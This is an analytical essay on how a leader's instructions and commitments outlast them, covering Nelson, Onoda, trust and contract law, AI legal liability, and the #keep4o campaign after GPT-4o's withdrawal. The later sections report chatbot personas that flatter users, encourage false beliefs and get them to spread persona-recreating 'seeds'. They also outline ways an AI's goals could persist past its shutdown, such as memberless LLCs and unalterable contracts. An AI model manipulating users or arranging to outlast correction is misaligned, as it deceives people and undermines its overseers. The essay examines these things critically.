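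The memorandum left a great deal open. It gave Nelson's second-in-command, Cuthbert Collingwood, complete control of one column, and Nelson wrote to him that he wanted "to give full scope to your judgment". For captains who couldn't see or understand the signals, Nelson wrote that nobody could go far wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. He also explained the plan to his officers in person. "Some shed tears, all approved," he told his mistress, Lady Hamilton, in a letter that The Spectator (1913) quotes.

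Many of the details turned out to be wrong, but the aim and general method stayed the same. Nelson had planned for 40 British ships against 46, in two columns and a separate fast squadron. On 21 October he had 27 against 33, and he attacked in two columns without the squadron. A note in *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches* records that Captain George Hope, who commanded one of the ships, wrote on his copy of the memorandum that the attack had followed it.

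At about a quarter past one, a French musket ball broke Nelson's spine. His surgeon, Beatty, writes in *The Death of Lord Nelson* that he hid how serious the wound was from nearly everyone on board. Thomas Hardy, the captain of Nelson's ship, could not leave the deck to see him for over an hour. By then the British had captured 12 or 14 ships. Five from the front of the enemy's line had turned and seemed to be coming for the flagship, so Hardy, without asking anyone, had called over two or three fresh ships to meet them. Collingwood did not hear that Nelson was wounded until about two hours after the shot, and he had been directing his own column all that time. Nelson died at half past four, as the firing ended, and the British had not lost a ship.

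So Nelson's captains kept following his plan after he fell, though only for hours and in very favourable conditions. Both columns had already broken through the enemy's line by then, and most of the captains presumably thought he was still in charge. They could see their target and had their own reasons to win. Their crews were also better practised than the enemy's, which some historians consider more important than Nelson's tactics. The captains would hardly have stopped fighting without his memorandum.

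The captains had less to guide them once the battle was over. The dying Nelson wanted the fleet to anchor that evening. When Hardy suggested that Collingwood would now take charge, Nelson answered, "Not while I live, I hope, Hardy!" Hardy later passed the order on. According to the Collingwood Society's *Collingwood at Trafalgar*, Collingwood disagreed with it and made for Gibraltar with the disabled ships in tow, and anchored only when the weather got worse. The storm reached full force the next day and lasted, on and off, for four days. Collingwood destroyed some of the captured ships, others sank or escaped, and only four remained in British hands.

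Anchoring sooner might not have saved the ships, since many were badly damaged. But Collingwood was an old friend who shared Nelson's aim and knew exactly what he had ordered, yet within hours of Nelson's death he decided to do something else. As Nelson's successor, he had the authority to judge the new circumstances himself, and Nelson could no longer argue with him.

### Onoda's private war

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, arrived on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944. He had orders to wreck the airstrip and the pier before the Americans landed, and never to surrender or take his own life. Senior officers on the island blocked the sabotage because they were preparing to evacuate, according to The Fiji Times' *29 years of own war*. After the landing in February 1945, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi ordered him to stand and fight, and promised the army would come back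 for him, whether it took three years or five.

Japan surrendered that August. Onoda and three other soldiers stayed in the hills. In October they saw a leaflet announcing the end of the war, and more followed. The Independent reports that Onoda later said the leaflets were "filled with mistakes", which he took as a sign of an American plot. In 1952 an aircraft dropped letters and photographs from the men's families, and the group decided these were a trick too.

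By then they were doing little for Japan. Onoda's mission "became one of survival", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiroo Onoda dies at 91; last Japanese soldier to surrender after WWII*. The men stole rice and shot cows, and islanders accuse them of killing up to 30 people. As late as 1972, Onoda and his last companion were burning villagers' harvested rice to signal to Japanese forces that they were still on duty. Police killed the companion during one of these raids.

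In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and told him the war was long over. Onoda replied that he would go on fighting until an order relieved him of his duty, according to a newspaper account quoted by the broadcaster WILL. The Japanese government found his old commander, Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller, and flew him to the island. Onoda surrendered in March, after Taniguchi officially relieved him, as Langbart (2023) recounts in *Onoda of the Jungle*. He had held out for more than 28 years after Japan's surrender.

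Onoda adapted to his circumstances rather than repeating a fixed step. He moved around to avoid patrols, nursed a wounded companion for months and examined each leaflet for signs of forgery. He pursued his goal very capably, but that goal was to hold out until somebody relieved him. Holding out had been a means of helping Japan win the war, and it stopped serving that purpose in 1945. His orders had no end date, and he suspected an enemy trick in each attempt to correct him. Taniguchi finally relieved him on behalf of an army that no longer existed. Onoda's immediate superior, a general, was dead, but Onoda accepted Taniguchi's word. An instruction like this can require a particular person to call the follower off.

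Onoda may not have been simply obeying. Beatrice Trefalt, a scholar of Japan, doubts he was unaware that the war was over, since he had newspapers and a transistor radio. The ghostwriter of his memoir later claimed that Onoda knew and chose to continue. If so, the order justified what he wanted to do anyway, and the case is weaker evidence that instructions can make people persist.

Onoda's case shows that obedience can outlast its purpose by decades, but it was very unusual. Japan had millions of soldiers in 1945, and only one is known to have held out longer than Onoda: Teruo Nakamura, who surrendered in Indonesia in December 1974.

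### Who would interpret an AI's instructions?

Suppose an AI asks two volunteers, Ana and Ben, to keep Devoe Park clean and keep the neighbours involved, and is then shut down. A year later, the city offers to send a paid crew every week if the volunteers stop organising clean-ups. Ana wants to accept because the park would be cleaner, but Ben wants to refuse because the clean-ups keep the neighbours involved. Part of the instruction supports each of them, and the AI never told them which part mattered more.

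Ana and Ben have no superior to ask, as two officers would, and no legal duty to interpret the AI's wishes, as trustees have with a charity's founder. They might persuade the city to allow one volunteer day a season, which would be a good solution. But Ana might accept the offer on the group's behalf while Ben collects signatures against it, and the city might lose patience and withdraw. The park would then be no better off, even though both had adjusted to events and worked hard for what they thought the AI wanted.

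Such disagreements would be common even among sincere followers. If two followers each have an even chance of reading an instruction as the AI would have, and they judge independently, both are right a quarter of the time. Half the time only one is right, and nobody can prove which. The 20-step plan has one surprise on average, but people following a standing instruction with no end date keep facing new ones.

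An AI might try to prevent this by writing much more than Nelson did, with guidance for hundreds of situations. That would help in the situations it foresaw. In the others, each side of a dispute would have more text to quote, just as both sides of the Bitcoin dispute quoted Nakamoto's old posts. Dotterer's observations also suggest that people lose sight of an aim when it comes with too much detail about method.

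An AI could make matters worse by telling its followers different things. Nelson's captains all had the same memorandum and could discuss it over dinner. An AI that persuades people one at a time may tell Ana mostly about litter and Ben mostly about community, because that is what each of them cares about. They would then disagree partly because their instructions differed, and they might not find this out until the first hard decision.

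Rehearsal might narrow these gaps. After the battalion experiment, it was proposed that commanders and subordinates work separately through the same imaginary surprises, then compare their answers. The experiment didn't test whether this method works, but an AI could use it with every follower far more easily than a colonel could. Followers could also ask another AI what the first would have wanted. The second AI could find the relevant passages quickly, but Ana and Ben would probably describe the problem differently and get different answers, and neither would have to accept the other's.

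People who disagree with a group's reading of its instructions can also leave, and those who stay then do the interpreting. Yuichi Akatsu, one of Onoda's three companions, slipped away in 1949 and surrendered the following year. He had been the most willing to believe that their orders had lapsed, and nobody was left to argue for that reading. The others regarded him as a deserter and became even more cautious. A small group that loses its doubters may follow its instructions more and more strictly, even after those instructions have stopped serving any purpose.

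## Commitments that bind third parties

A *standing commitment* is an obligation to or by a third party that stays in force without further action by the originator. People follow a standing instruction only while they want to or believe they must, as Onoda apparently did, but a contract also binds people who have stopped caring. If a firm has been paid to clean Devoe Park every Saturday for five years, and its owner decides the project is silly and stops sending the crew, the customer can sue.

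Courts have had to decide what happens to such obligations when one party dies. Most of the rules below are from the United States and vary somewhat by state.

### Authority and offers usually end at death

In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal's death ends the agent's authority, but only once the agent learns of it. Restatements summarise American case law, and courts often follow them but don't have to. In Arizona, under the State Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, anything an agent does in good faith under a durable power of attorney before learning of the principal's death generally binds the principal's successors.

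An agent can appear to have authority for a little while after the authority itself ends. A supplier who has dealt with the same agent for years may have no reason to suspect a change. The agent's "apparent authority" continues as long as the supplier reasonably believes the agent is still authorized.

Some powers are meant to outlast the person who grants them. If a borrower gives a lender the power to sell her van if she fails to repay a loan, her death does not cancel that power as long as the debt survives her. The power lasts because it protects the lender's interests, as Bitcoin's rewards serve the miners' interests. The lender needs that protection even more once the borrower is dead.

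An offer that nobody has accepted also lapses if either party dies or loses legal capacity. *Expiration of offer by death or incapacity of either party* (Louisiana State Legislature, 1984) states this rule, and most American courts follow it. *The Death of Offers* (Ricks, 2004) reports that academics have attacked the rule for at least a century. Section 48 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts keeps it but describes it as a relic of the old idea that a contract needs a "meeting of the minds".

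Ricks agrees with the critics about the theory but defends most of the results. A buyer who accepts an offer after hearing that the seller has died can hardly believe it still stands. A buyer who accepts without knowing of the death, but has spent nothing, loses only the deal they expected. The rule may be unjust to a buyer who has spent money relying on the offer. In all but one of the cases Ricks found, the person making the offer had given no sign of wanting it to survive their death, so courts have little experience with originators who plan for their own absence. Such an originator could sell an option, taking payment to keep an offer open. Under section 37 of the same Restatement, death does not normally end an option.

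### Contracts pass to the estate

Death usually changes less once both sides have agreed to a contract. The dead person's estate takes over the contract, and an executor or administrator has to deal with it. Under the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Olen Spann Estate v. Kennedy & Son*, for example, a court can compel an executor to complete a sale that the dead person had agreed to. The main exception is work that only the dead person could do, so a portrait painter's heirs don't have to paint the portraits the painter had agreed to paint.

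Courts sometimes disagree about which contracts are personal. David Sauder, a Kansas farmer who worked other people's land and paid them with a share of the crop, died on 30 March 2004, just before planting season. His father and nephew soon planted corn on the land. A court appointed administrators for his estate a month after his death, and the estate later claimed his share of the crop. Courts in Illinois and several other states treat this kind of lease as personal because the landlord's income depends on the tenant's skill. In *In re Estate of Sauder* (2007), the Kansas Supreme Court held that such a lease normally survives the tenant, as Sauder's did, and that the administrators must ensure that somebody meets his obligations. But it also held that a landlord needn't lose a season's income while nobody plants.

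An estate can also decide to break a contract. *Special Cases*, a guide to Colorado law, describes the choice as a comparison of costs. If finishing a footbridge would cost the estate $80,000 and breaking the contract would cost $50,000 in damages, a careful executor will break it, and the other party will receive the damages instead of the bridge.

The same can happen to promises that people made to the originator. If the customer who paid for Saturday cleanings of Devoe Park dies, the heirs may prefer a refund, and the cleaning firm may be glad to give one. Contract law protects the bargain's value to the people who now hold it, but doesn't require them to care why the originator made it.

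### Trusts, which can last for centuries

A charitable trust is the most thorough arrangement humans have made for pursuing a dead person's goal. Its founder, the settlor, gives property to a trustee, who has a legal duty to use it for a stated purpose. The trustee can take a salary, hire staff, change suppliers and sue people who don't deliver. If the trustee dies, a court can appoint another, so someone is always responsible for applying the old instructions to new facts, under a court's supervision.

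The law puts stricter limits on private trusts meant to last forever. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a gift is valid only if it is certain from the start that anyone who becomes entitled to it will do so within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the gift was made. A woman can leave money in her will to whichever of her grandchildren reach 21, because all of them will do so within 21 years of their parents' deaths, but she can't leave it to her first descendant to walk on Mars, who might be born in 300 years. In Texas, according to CALI's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts*, the rule voids perpetual private trusts but does not apply to charitable ones. Some states, such as South Dakota, have abolished it for private trusts too.

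A trust gets the exemption only if its purpose counts as charitable, as education and the relief of poverty do. A fund for getting MJ Rathbun's code into matplotlib probably would not qualify. Under the Uniform Trust Code, which most US states have adopted in some form, courts will enforce a trust with a non-charitable purpose for at most 21 years.

A trust that can last forever will sometimes outlive its purpose. Courts then use *cy-près* ("as near as possible") to redirect the money to a similar purpose. Francis Jackson, for example, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. After the United States abolished slavery, the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the money in 1867 to the education of freed slaves.

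A related doctrine, called deviation, lets a court keep a trust's purpose but change the means. Section 381 of the Restatement (Second) of Trusts allows this only if obeying the settlor's term is impossible or illegal, or if unforeseen circumstances mean that obeying it would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purpose. Section 66 of the Restatement (Third) is looser, letting a court change terms about administration or distribution if circumstances have changed unexpectedly and the new arrangement would further the purpose. A founder's unusual wishes are therefore less secure under the looser test, because after an unexpected change a court can override them without finding that they do real damage.

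### What remains of Albert Barnes's instructions

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on modern art when many people still found such art grotesque. In 1922 he set up a foundation with a $6 million endowment in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. Its stated purpose, according to Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered*, was "the advancement of education and the appreciation of the fine arts". The foundation was a school, where Barnes hung paintings from different periods together, with tools and other objects among them, so that students could see what they had in common.

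Albert Barnes instructed that after he and his wife died, "all the paintings" were to "remain in exactly the places they are". He also barred anyone from adding to the collection or putting up another building. ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes' Shaken Foundation* (2023) reproduces a clause that forbade lending or selling any picture and allowed one to be removed only if it had decayed until it was worthless.

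Barnes died in 1951. The first big change came ten years later, after Pennsylvania's Attorney General argued that a foundation with a public charity's tax exemption had to let the public in. The money later ran short, which Goldman blames on decades of litigation and Barnes's restrictions on how the foundation could invest. The original $6 million was worth about $70 million in 2002 prices. With a return of 4% above inflation, a fund of that size can pay out $2.8 million a year forever, but spending $4 million a year would empty it in about 31 years.

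In 2002 the trustees asked a court for permission to move the gallery to the centre of Philadelphia. The Pew Charitable Trusts and other donors had offered more than $150 million to rescue the foundation, on condition that it move and expand its board from five trustees to fifteen. Barnes had spent much of his life feuding with the same sort of people, the city's cultural elite.

Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board in January 2004 but was not yet convinced the move was necessary. He told the foundation to find out whether it could raise $50 million by selling land and art that did not hang in the gallery. Lawyers for a group of students argued that such sales and higher admission prices would be enough. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reports that in December Ott found that sales would bring in only $20 million and allowed the move as "the least drastic modification" of Barnes's plan.

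The gallery opened in Philadelphia in 2012. Artdaily's *The Barnes Foundation loosens its straitjacket* reports that the new building reproduces the original arrangement to within an eighth of an inch. In 2023 the court also relaxed the ban on loans, within limits that the Center for Art Law (2023) lists.

| What Barnes laid down | What has happened to it |
|---|---|
| Promote education and the appreciation of art | Still the stated purpose |
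| Keep the paintings exactly where they hang | Same arrangement, in a different building |
| Keep the gallery in Lower Merion | In Philadelphia since 2012 |
| Restrict admission | Open to the public, at first on limited days, since 1961 |
| Never lend a picture | Up to 20 paintings may be away at once, for up to 12 months |
| Have five trustees | Up to fifteen trustees since the 2004 rulings |

Whether this was faithful to Barnes depends on how broadly one states his goal, as with the clean-up in the wrong park. More people now see the paintings, and the teaching goes on. The Barnes Foundation (2023) defends the loans by pointing out that he lent pictures himself, though Goldman writes that he did so rarely and grudgingly, and the ban in his deed applied after his death. The deed also provided that if the trust became impossible to run, its assets should go to an institution in Philadelphia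 or its suburbs, so he had not ruled out the city altogether. But a museum on Philadelphia's main cultural boulevard differs from the arrangement he had carefully specified.

Goldman lived near the proposed site and openly wanted the move, but he concludes that the courts applied something like the looser test even though Pennsylvania had adopted the stricter one. In 2010 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A lawyerly assessment of breaking Barnes' trust* noted that judges regularly replace restrictions with terms that would probably have appalled the donors.

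Part of the problem was that hardly anyone in court argued for Barnes's instructions. The trustees formally spoke for him, but they had asked for the change. Apart from them, only the Attorney General had the power to demand information about alternatives, and his office supported the move before the hearings began. Ott complained that this left him to raise the hard questions. The students could advise the court but had no right to appeal. Barnes's money had paid for a succession of capable people who looked after his foundation and adapted to events, but by then they were working more to ensure the foundation's survival than to preserve the particular school he had designed.

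A dispute in California ended differently. When Beryl Buck died in 1975, she left $7.6 million for the needy and other charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, *The San Francisco Foundation*, 1998). Most of it was in shares of an oil company, and a takeover soon made the bequest worth hundreds of millions. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, thought the petition was unlikely to succeed unless the courts read "impracticability", the ground for cy-près, very broadly. In 1986 the judge refused, and the money stayed in Marin under a new trustee.

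The case for changing Buck's terms was arguably at least as good as the case for moving Barnes's gallery, since the money could have helped many more poor people elsewhere. But Marin's officials and charities fought the petition because they stood to lose a great deal, and California's Attorney General opposed it too. Two cases from different states are weak evidence, especially since the San Francisco Foundation's problem was too much money rather than too little. But a founder's instruction is probably safer if obeying it benefits people who can hire lawyers.

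### Promises that no court enforces

Most people who help with an AI's project will never sign a contract, but they may still feel committed to one another. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains such commitments with the example of two people walking together. If one turns back without a word, the other has a right to object, even though neither promised anything.

In books such as *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), Gilbert argues that the walkers have made a *joint commitment*. Each has openly shown that he is ready to walk with the other, and together they have committed themselves to doing it as a body. If each had only decided privately to walk in the same direction, either could change his mind whenever he liked. But because they made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone unless they have agreed otherwise. Even if one of them is bored and cold, he still owes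 it to the other to continue, or at least to ask to stop.

Michael Bratman, another philosopher of shared action, objects that people can intend to do something together without owing each other anything. Two amateur musicians might play duets every week on the understanding that either may stop at any time. When people do have obligations, he thinks ordinary moral principles can explain them, such as that you shouldn't encourage someone to rely on you and then let them down. Gilbert can reply that the musicians have agreed to an unusual exit rule, so the example isn't conclusive.

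Both views are hard to apply to someone who no longer exists. A surviving walker can't be bound forever just because the dead one can't agree to release him, although the rule that nobody can cancel alone would imply this if taken literally. Gilbert's own idea may explain why he isn't bound, since the two were committed to acting as a body and one person isn't a body. With three or more people, the survivors could still be jointly committed, and presumably they could also release one another without asking the dead. On Bratman's view, whether the promise still binds depends on whether somebody living relies on it.

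If an AI gets Ana and Ben to agree that they will both look after the park, it hardly matters whether the AI was a party to the agreement. After the AI shuts down, Ana still can't drop out without letting Ben down, which may keep her going when the work is unpleasant. But if both of them want to stop, they can release each other from the agreement.

### Who answers for an AI's promises?

An AI is not a legal person, so it can't owe anyone money or own the funds to pay them. According to the American textbook writer Kleinberger (2011), a computer program also can't be an agent in the legal sense, even when it acts as an intermediary. An AI's commitments therefore usually bind whoever operates it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. A model law adopted by the United Nations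 trade law commission in 2024 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them, unless the parties agree otherwise.

An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. The airline tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him because it had carelessly misinformed him.

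Agreements between trading programs can be binding too. In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a program owned by the company B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court held that the reversal had broken Quoine's contract with B2C2. To judge whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had in mind when he wrote the software.

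Modern AI agents make it harder to decide who is responsible for a deal, because nobody writes out in advance what the agent will offer. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within months. The instruction doesn't settle which sites the agent may use, when it has to ask, or whether it may pass work to others. Lawyers have two main ways of thinking about the deals an agent makes. If the AI is a tool, like a fax machine, its user is responsible for whatever it sends. If courts borrow the rules for human agents, the user is responsible only for deals the AI had, or reasonably appeared to have, authority to make. Kolt uses the rules for human agents to analyse the problem but warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents that act at superhuman speed and scale. A 2025 discussion paper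 from the Law Commission of England and Wales raised the more radical possibility of giving some AI systems their own legal personality.

When an AI makes an offer on a company's behalf, shutting down the AI doesn't end the offer, because for now the law treats the company as the party to the contract, and the company still exists. The offer stays open until the company withdraws it or the time for accepting it runs out. By contrast, a human trader's own offer might lapse if the trader died.

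The operator, however, can decide how to deal with these commitments after the AI is shut down. Suppose the advertising agency that ran on Kimi had booked a year of advertisements before the organisers dropped it. The organisers could run the advertisements, negotiate to cancel them for less, or refuse to pay and risk a lawsuit. They would choose whatever suited them, and they would no longer be trying to get newsletter subscribers through that agency. They would have to find the bookings first, which could be difficult if an AI had made thousands of small deals. If nobody can identify the operator, as was the case with MJ Rathbun, the other party may have a valid contract but no one to sue.

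The most durable commitments an AI arranges would probably be ones that neither it nor its operator is a party to. If it persuades a city and a cleaning firm to sign a five-year contract for cleaning a park, shutting down the AI has no legal effect on the contract. The firm wants the income and the city wants a clean park, so each has a reason to hold the other to the agreement. They can also agree to amend it at any time, regardless of what the AI wanted.

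A supporter could set up a charitable trust for the AI's goal. The AI could draft the deed, but a court interpreting it would ask what the supporter had intended. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a way to do without the supporter. Somebody would form a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires it to follow an AI's decisions, and then resign, leaving the company with no members. Critics reply that American statutes generally dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Even if the scheme worked, shutting down the AI would leave nobody to run the company unless the agreement named a successor.

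### Contracts that nobody can change

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record like Bitcoin's, that moves money when certain conditions are met. Some smart contracts have no owner and cannot be altered, so no executor can decide to pay damages instead because that would be cheaper, and no trustee can ask a judge for permission to depart from the terms.

Governments have found such programs hard to stop. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that mix payments to hide where the money came from. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the sanctions law didn't cover the contracts nobody could alter, because they weren't anyone's property. The programs kept running throughout the sanctions, which the Treasury lifted in 2025.

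People can sometimes renegotiate even these commitments if enough of them agree. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO to take ether worth about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users switched to a version of its transaction record that returned the money. A minority refused on principle, and their version still exists as Ethereum Classic.

A smart contract is poorly suited to a goal like keeping a park clean, because it can't detect litter. It could pay $100 every Saturday to whoever cleans Devoe Park, but someone would have to report that the work had been done, and the contract would pay whether or not the report was true.

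## What GPT-4o's users did when it was withdrawn

Contracts and instructions help people manage without the originator, but an AI's supporters can also try to get the AI switched back on. *Restoration* is action by others that brings the originator back into operation. Human followers can rarely attempt it, because although they may free a leader from prison, they can't revive one who has died. A company that retires an AI model usually keeps the files, so it can bring the model back later.

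The clearest case so far is GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024 that some ChatGPT users came to regard as a close friend.

### Two withdrawals

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Some users had lost a tool they worked with, and others felt they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Three days after the removal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would return and admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. Paying users could soon select it again, but free users could not.

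OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It had announced the withdrawal on 29 January, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). By then it had used the complaints from August to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality.

OpenAI's announcement did not specify which users the 0.1% was a share of. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement objects that the total included about 800 million people, most of whom used the free version and couldn't select GPT-4o. 0.1% of that total would be 800,000 people a day, or fewer if OpenAI counted only those who opened ChatGPT that day. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would equal 2% of those who could select GPT-4o. So the figure may be correct and still understate how popular GPT-4o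 was among people who could use it.

GPT-4o also remained available outside the ordinary ChatGPT app. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses and schools could keep using it in their customised chatbots until April. Developers could still connect their own software to it through OpenAI's API, although VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reported that OpenAI would remove one version in February. OpenAI has scheduled the last two text versions for shutdown in January 2027, but may let some developers reserve dedicated capacity after that.

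| Where people could use GPT-4o | Last date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for paying users | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version named chatgpt-4o-latest | 16 February 2026 |
| Customised chatbots for businesses and schools | 3 April 2026 |
| API, the original version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, the versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

### The campaign after February

The largest petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT dates from April 2025, before either withdrawal. It had more than 21,000 signatures on 16 February 2026, according to La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026). By October it had 23,930, according to IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese article about the campaign. It gained fewer than 3,000 signatures in almost eight months, or about 12 a day. Signatures accumulate, so the total can't show how many signers still care.

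A smaller group kept trying other methods. On 2 February, before the model was withdrawn, some users started a second petition asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for non-commercial research. In a press release on 10 February, the #keep4o campaign demanded continued access, the weights and a signed apology, and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards and hundreds of paper cranes.

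At the end of July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for anyone to use. It pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. If OpenAI wasn't ready to decide, the coalition asked it at least to promise not to delete the model. In October a long-standing supporter called BlueBeba proposed a general policy of archiving retired models and releasing their weights. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had not responded to these demands as of that month.

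In one way, the supporters were asking for more than they had lost. If the model's weights were public, anyone with suitable computers could run it, and OpenAI could never withdraw it again. The article is therefore only partly right that the supporters have asked for less and less, from having the model back to having it preserved.

### What the first protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, examined the protest of August 2025. Lai collected every public English-language post with the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read and labelled all of them. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o and about 13% expressed practical dependence on it; both figures include the 6% that expressed both. Almost 59% received none of the study's labels. The average account wrote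 nearly four posts, so a few prolific users may have influenced these shares.

Lai then used lists of key phrases to find posts about losing the choice of model and posts that framed the protest as a matter of rights, such as consent or having a say. Rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice and in 14.9% of the others. Grief and friendship were not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. This fits a well-known psychological theory that people resist harder when somebody openly restricts their freedom.

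The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. Almost all of the difference came from 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced", and 16 of those posts talked about rights. Of the 41 posts that described the loss of choice more mildly, 14.6% talked about rights, no higher than the share in the rest. People who write that a company "forced" something on them are probably already thinking about their rights, so both kinds of language may express the same complaint. Lai reports an association and does not claim that one caused the other.

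The #keep4o campaigners dropped that caution in their press release. They presented the study as proof that the uprising was "mathematically predictable" and wrote that someone whose choice is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. The study could not have measured who joined, because everyone in it had already posted under the campaign's hashtag. The campaigners passed on the parts that suited them, much as people did in the experiments on retelling.

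Few of the protesters wrote about moving to another service. One, whose companion was called Rui, explained, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai contrasts this with research on the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate, which found that some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. People who believe that their companion exists only in one company's model can't do that, so they can only try to persuade the company to change its decision.

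### Personas that users carried elsewhere

Other GPT-4o users did think they could move a companion. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay Adele Lopez posted in September 2025, describes people whose chatbot seemed to "awaken" as a distinct character, or persona, often one obsessed with spirals and its own consciousness. Lopez found hardly any cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase around the start of April. In nearly all the cases, the user had started with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o.

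Many of these users then started a project for the persona. Some published "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", which are records detailed enough to recreate a particular persona later or in a different model. They also founded discussion groups, argued for AI rights and posted long manifestos, some of which were openly meant for the training data of future models. A few wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez thought silly and unrealistic.

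Lopez found these cases by looking through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand, avoiding AI in case it sabotaged the results. She doesn't say how many accounts fit the pattern, and she had no comparison group. She saw only a few of the private conversations, so she usually couldn't tell whether the user or the chatbot had first suggested a project. Her essay is good evidence that seeds and spores exist, but weak evidence about how common they are or what causes them.

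In August 2025 she noticed that the phenomenon was declining. People began returning to their old interests and writing more of their own posts. She thinks this was probably because OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August. If so, much of the activity depended on a running model and faded within weeks of its removal.

But anyone who paid could use GPT-4o again within days. Perhaps most of those who lost interest were free users, or perhaps the restored model had less of an effect, as many users suspected. Other causes, such as the bad publicity about chatbots and delusions that summer, may explain some of the decline. New cases continued to appear after the removal, and many users went on writing seeds.

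Lopez expects the personas to survive even if every large AI company suppresses them, because people can load the seeds and spores into models that anyone can download. She tried a few seeds in GPT-5, and about half produced such a persona. So the text can carry a recognisable character from one model to another, as MJ Rathbun's soul document presumably could. It is harder to say whether this restores the originator. A user who thinks of the companion as a personality would say it does, while Rui's user would call the result an imitation.

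### Infected or convinced?

Lopez calls many of the personas parasites because they encourage false beliefs in their users and get those users to spread the pattern. She does not assume that a persona plans this, since biological parasites don't plan what they do.

A reader objected in the comments that the comparison leaves out the users' reasons. The reader argued that someone who believes a conscious being is trapped and asking for help would naturally publish its messages, which may be a mistake but is an ordinary kind of altruism. The reader likened the omission to describing Christianity as a strange text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings to read it in, without mentioning what Christians believe. Another reader defended the comparison, arguing that texts presented as coming from a conscious AI will spread whether or not they do. The first replied that this explanation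 already relies on psychology, because such texts spread only if people tend to believe and act on them.

Lopez agreed that most of these users acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. She thought a chatbot could be parasitic even if its user was willing.

The objection is convincing as a point about predicting people's behaviour. Someone who campaigns for an AI because they believe it is a person can still believe that after the shutdown, which gives them a reason to try to reverse the shutdown. Someone who campaigns because the AI keeps telling them they are special will probably stop when the praise does. The word "parasite" covers both cases. The cooling that Lopez saw looks more like the second kind of user and the long #keep4o campaign more like the first, although nobody has measured how far the two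 groups overlap.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, tries to make the comparison more useful by identifying the underlying pattern of information as the thing that gets copied and the persona as its symptom. A persona could then sincerely want to live in peace with people while the pattern behind it spreads aggressively and harms them. If this is right, the versions that survive will be the ones people and models pass on most, and nothing ensures that they stay close to what the first persona wanted.

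The essay predicts that by late 2026 there should be distinct strains, some suited to long private relationships and others to spreading on particular websites. It says that if the personas still look much the same by then, that would count against the theory. It adds that many strains may die out because companies replace their models every few months.

### Why "bring it back" is easy to share

Ana and Ben, the volunteers in Devoe Park, could not agree on what their AI would have wanted, but supporters who want an AI back have much less to interpret. They all know what they want and who can grant it. Each can sign a petition, cancel a subscription or post comments without waiting for the others, and these actions add up. In August 2025, thousands of people who mostly didn't know each other got a large company to reverse its decision in three days, with no plan and very little organisation.

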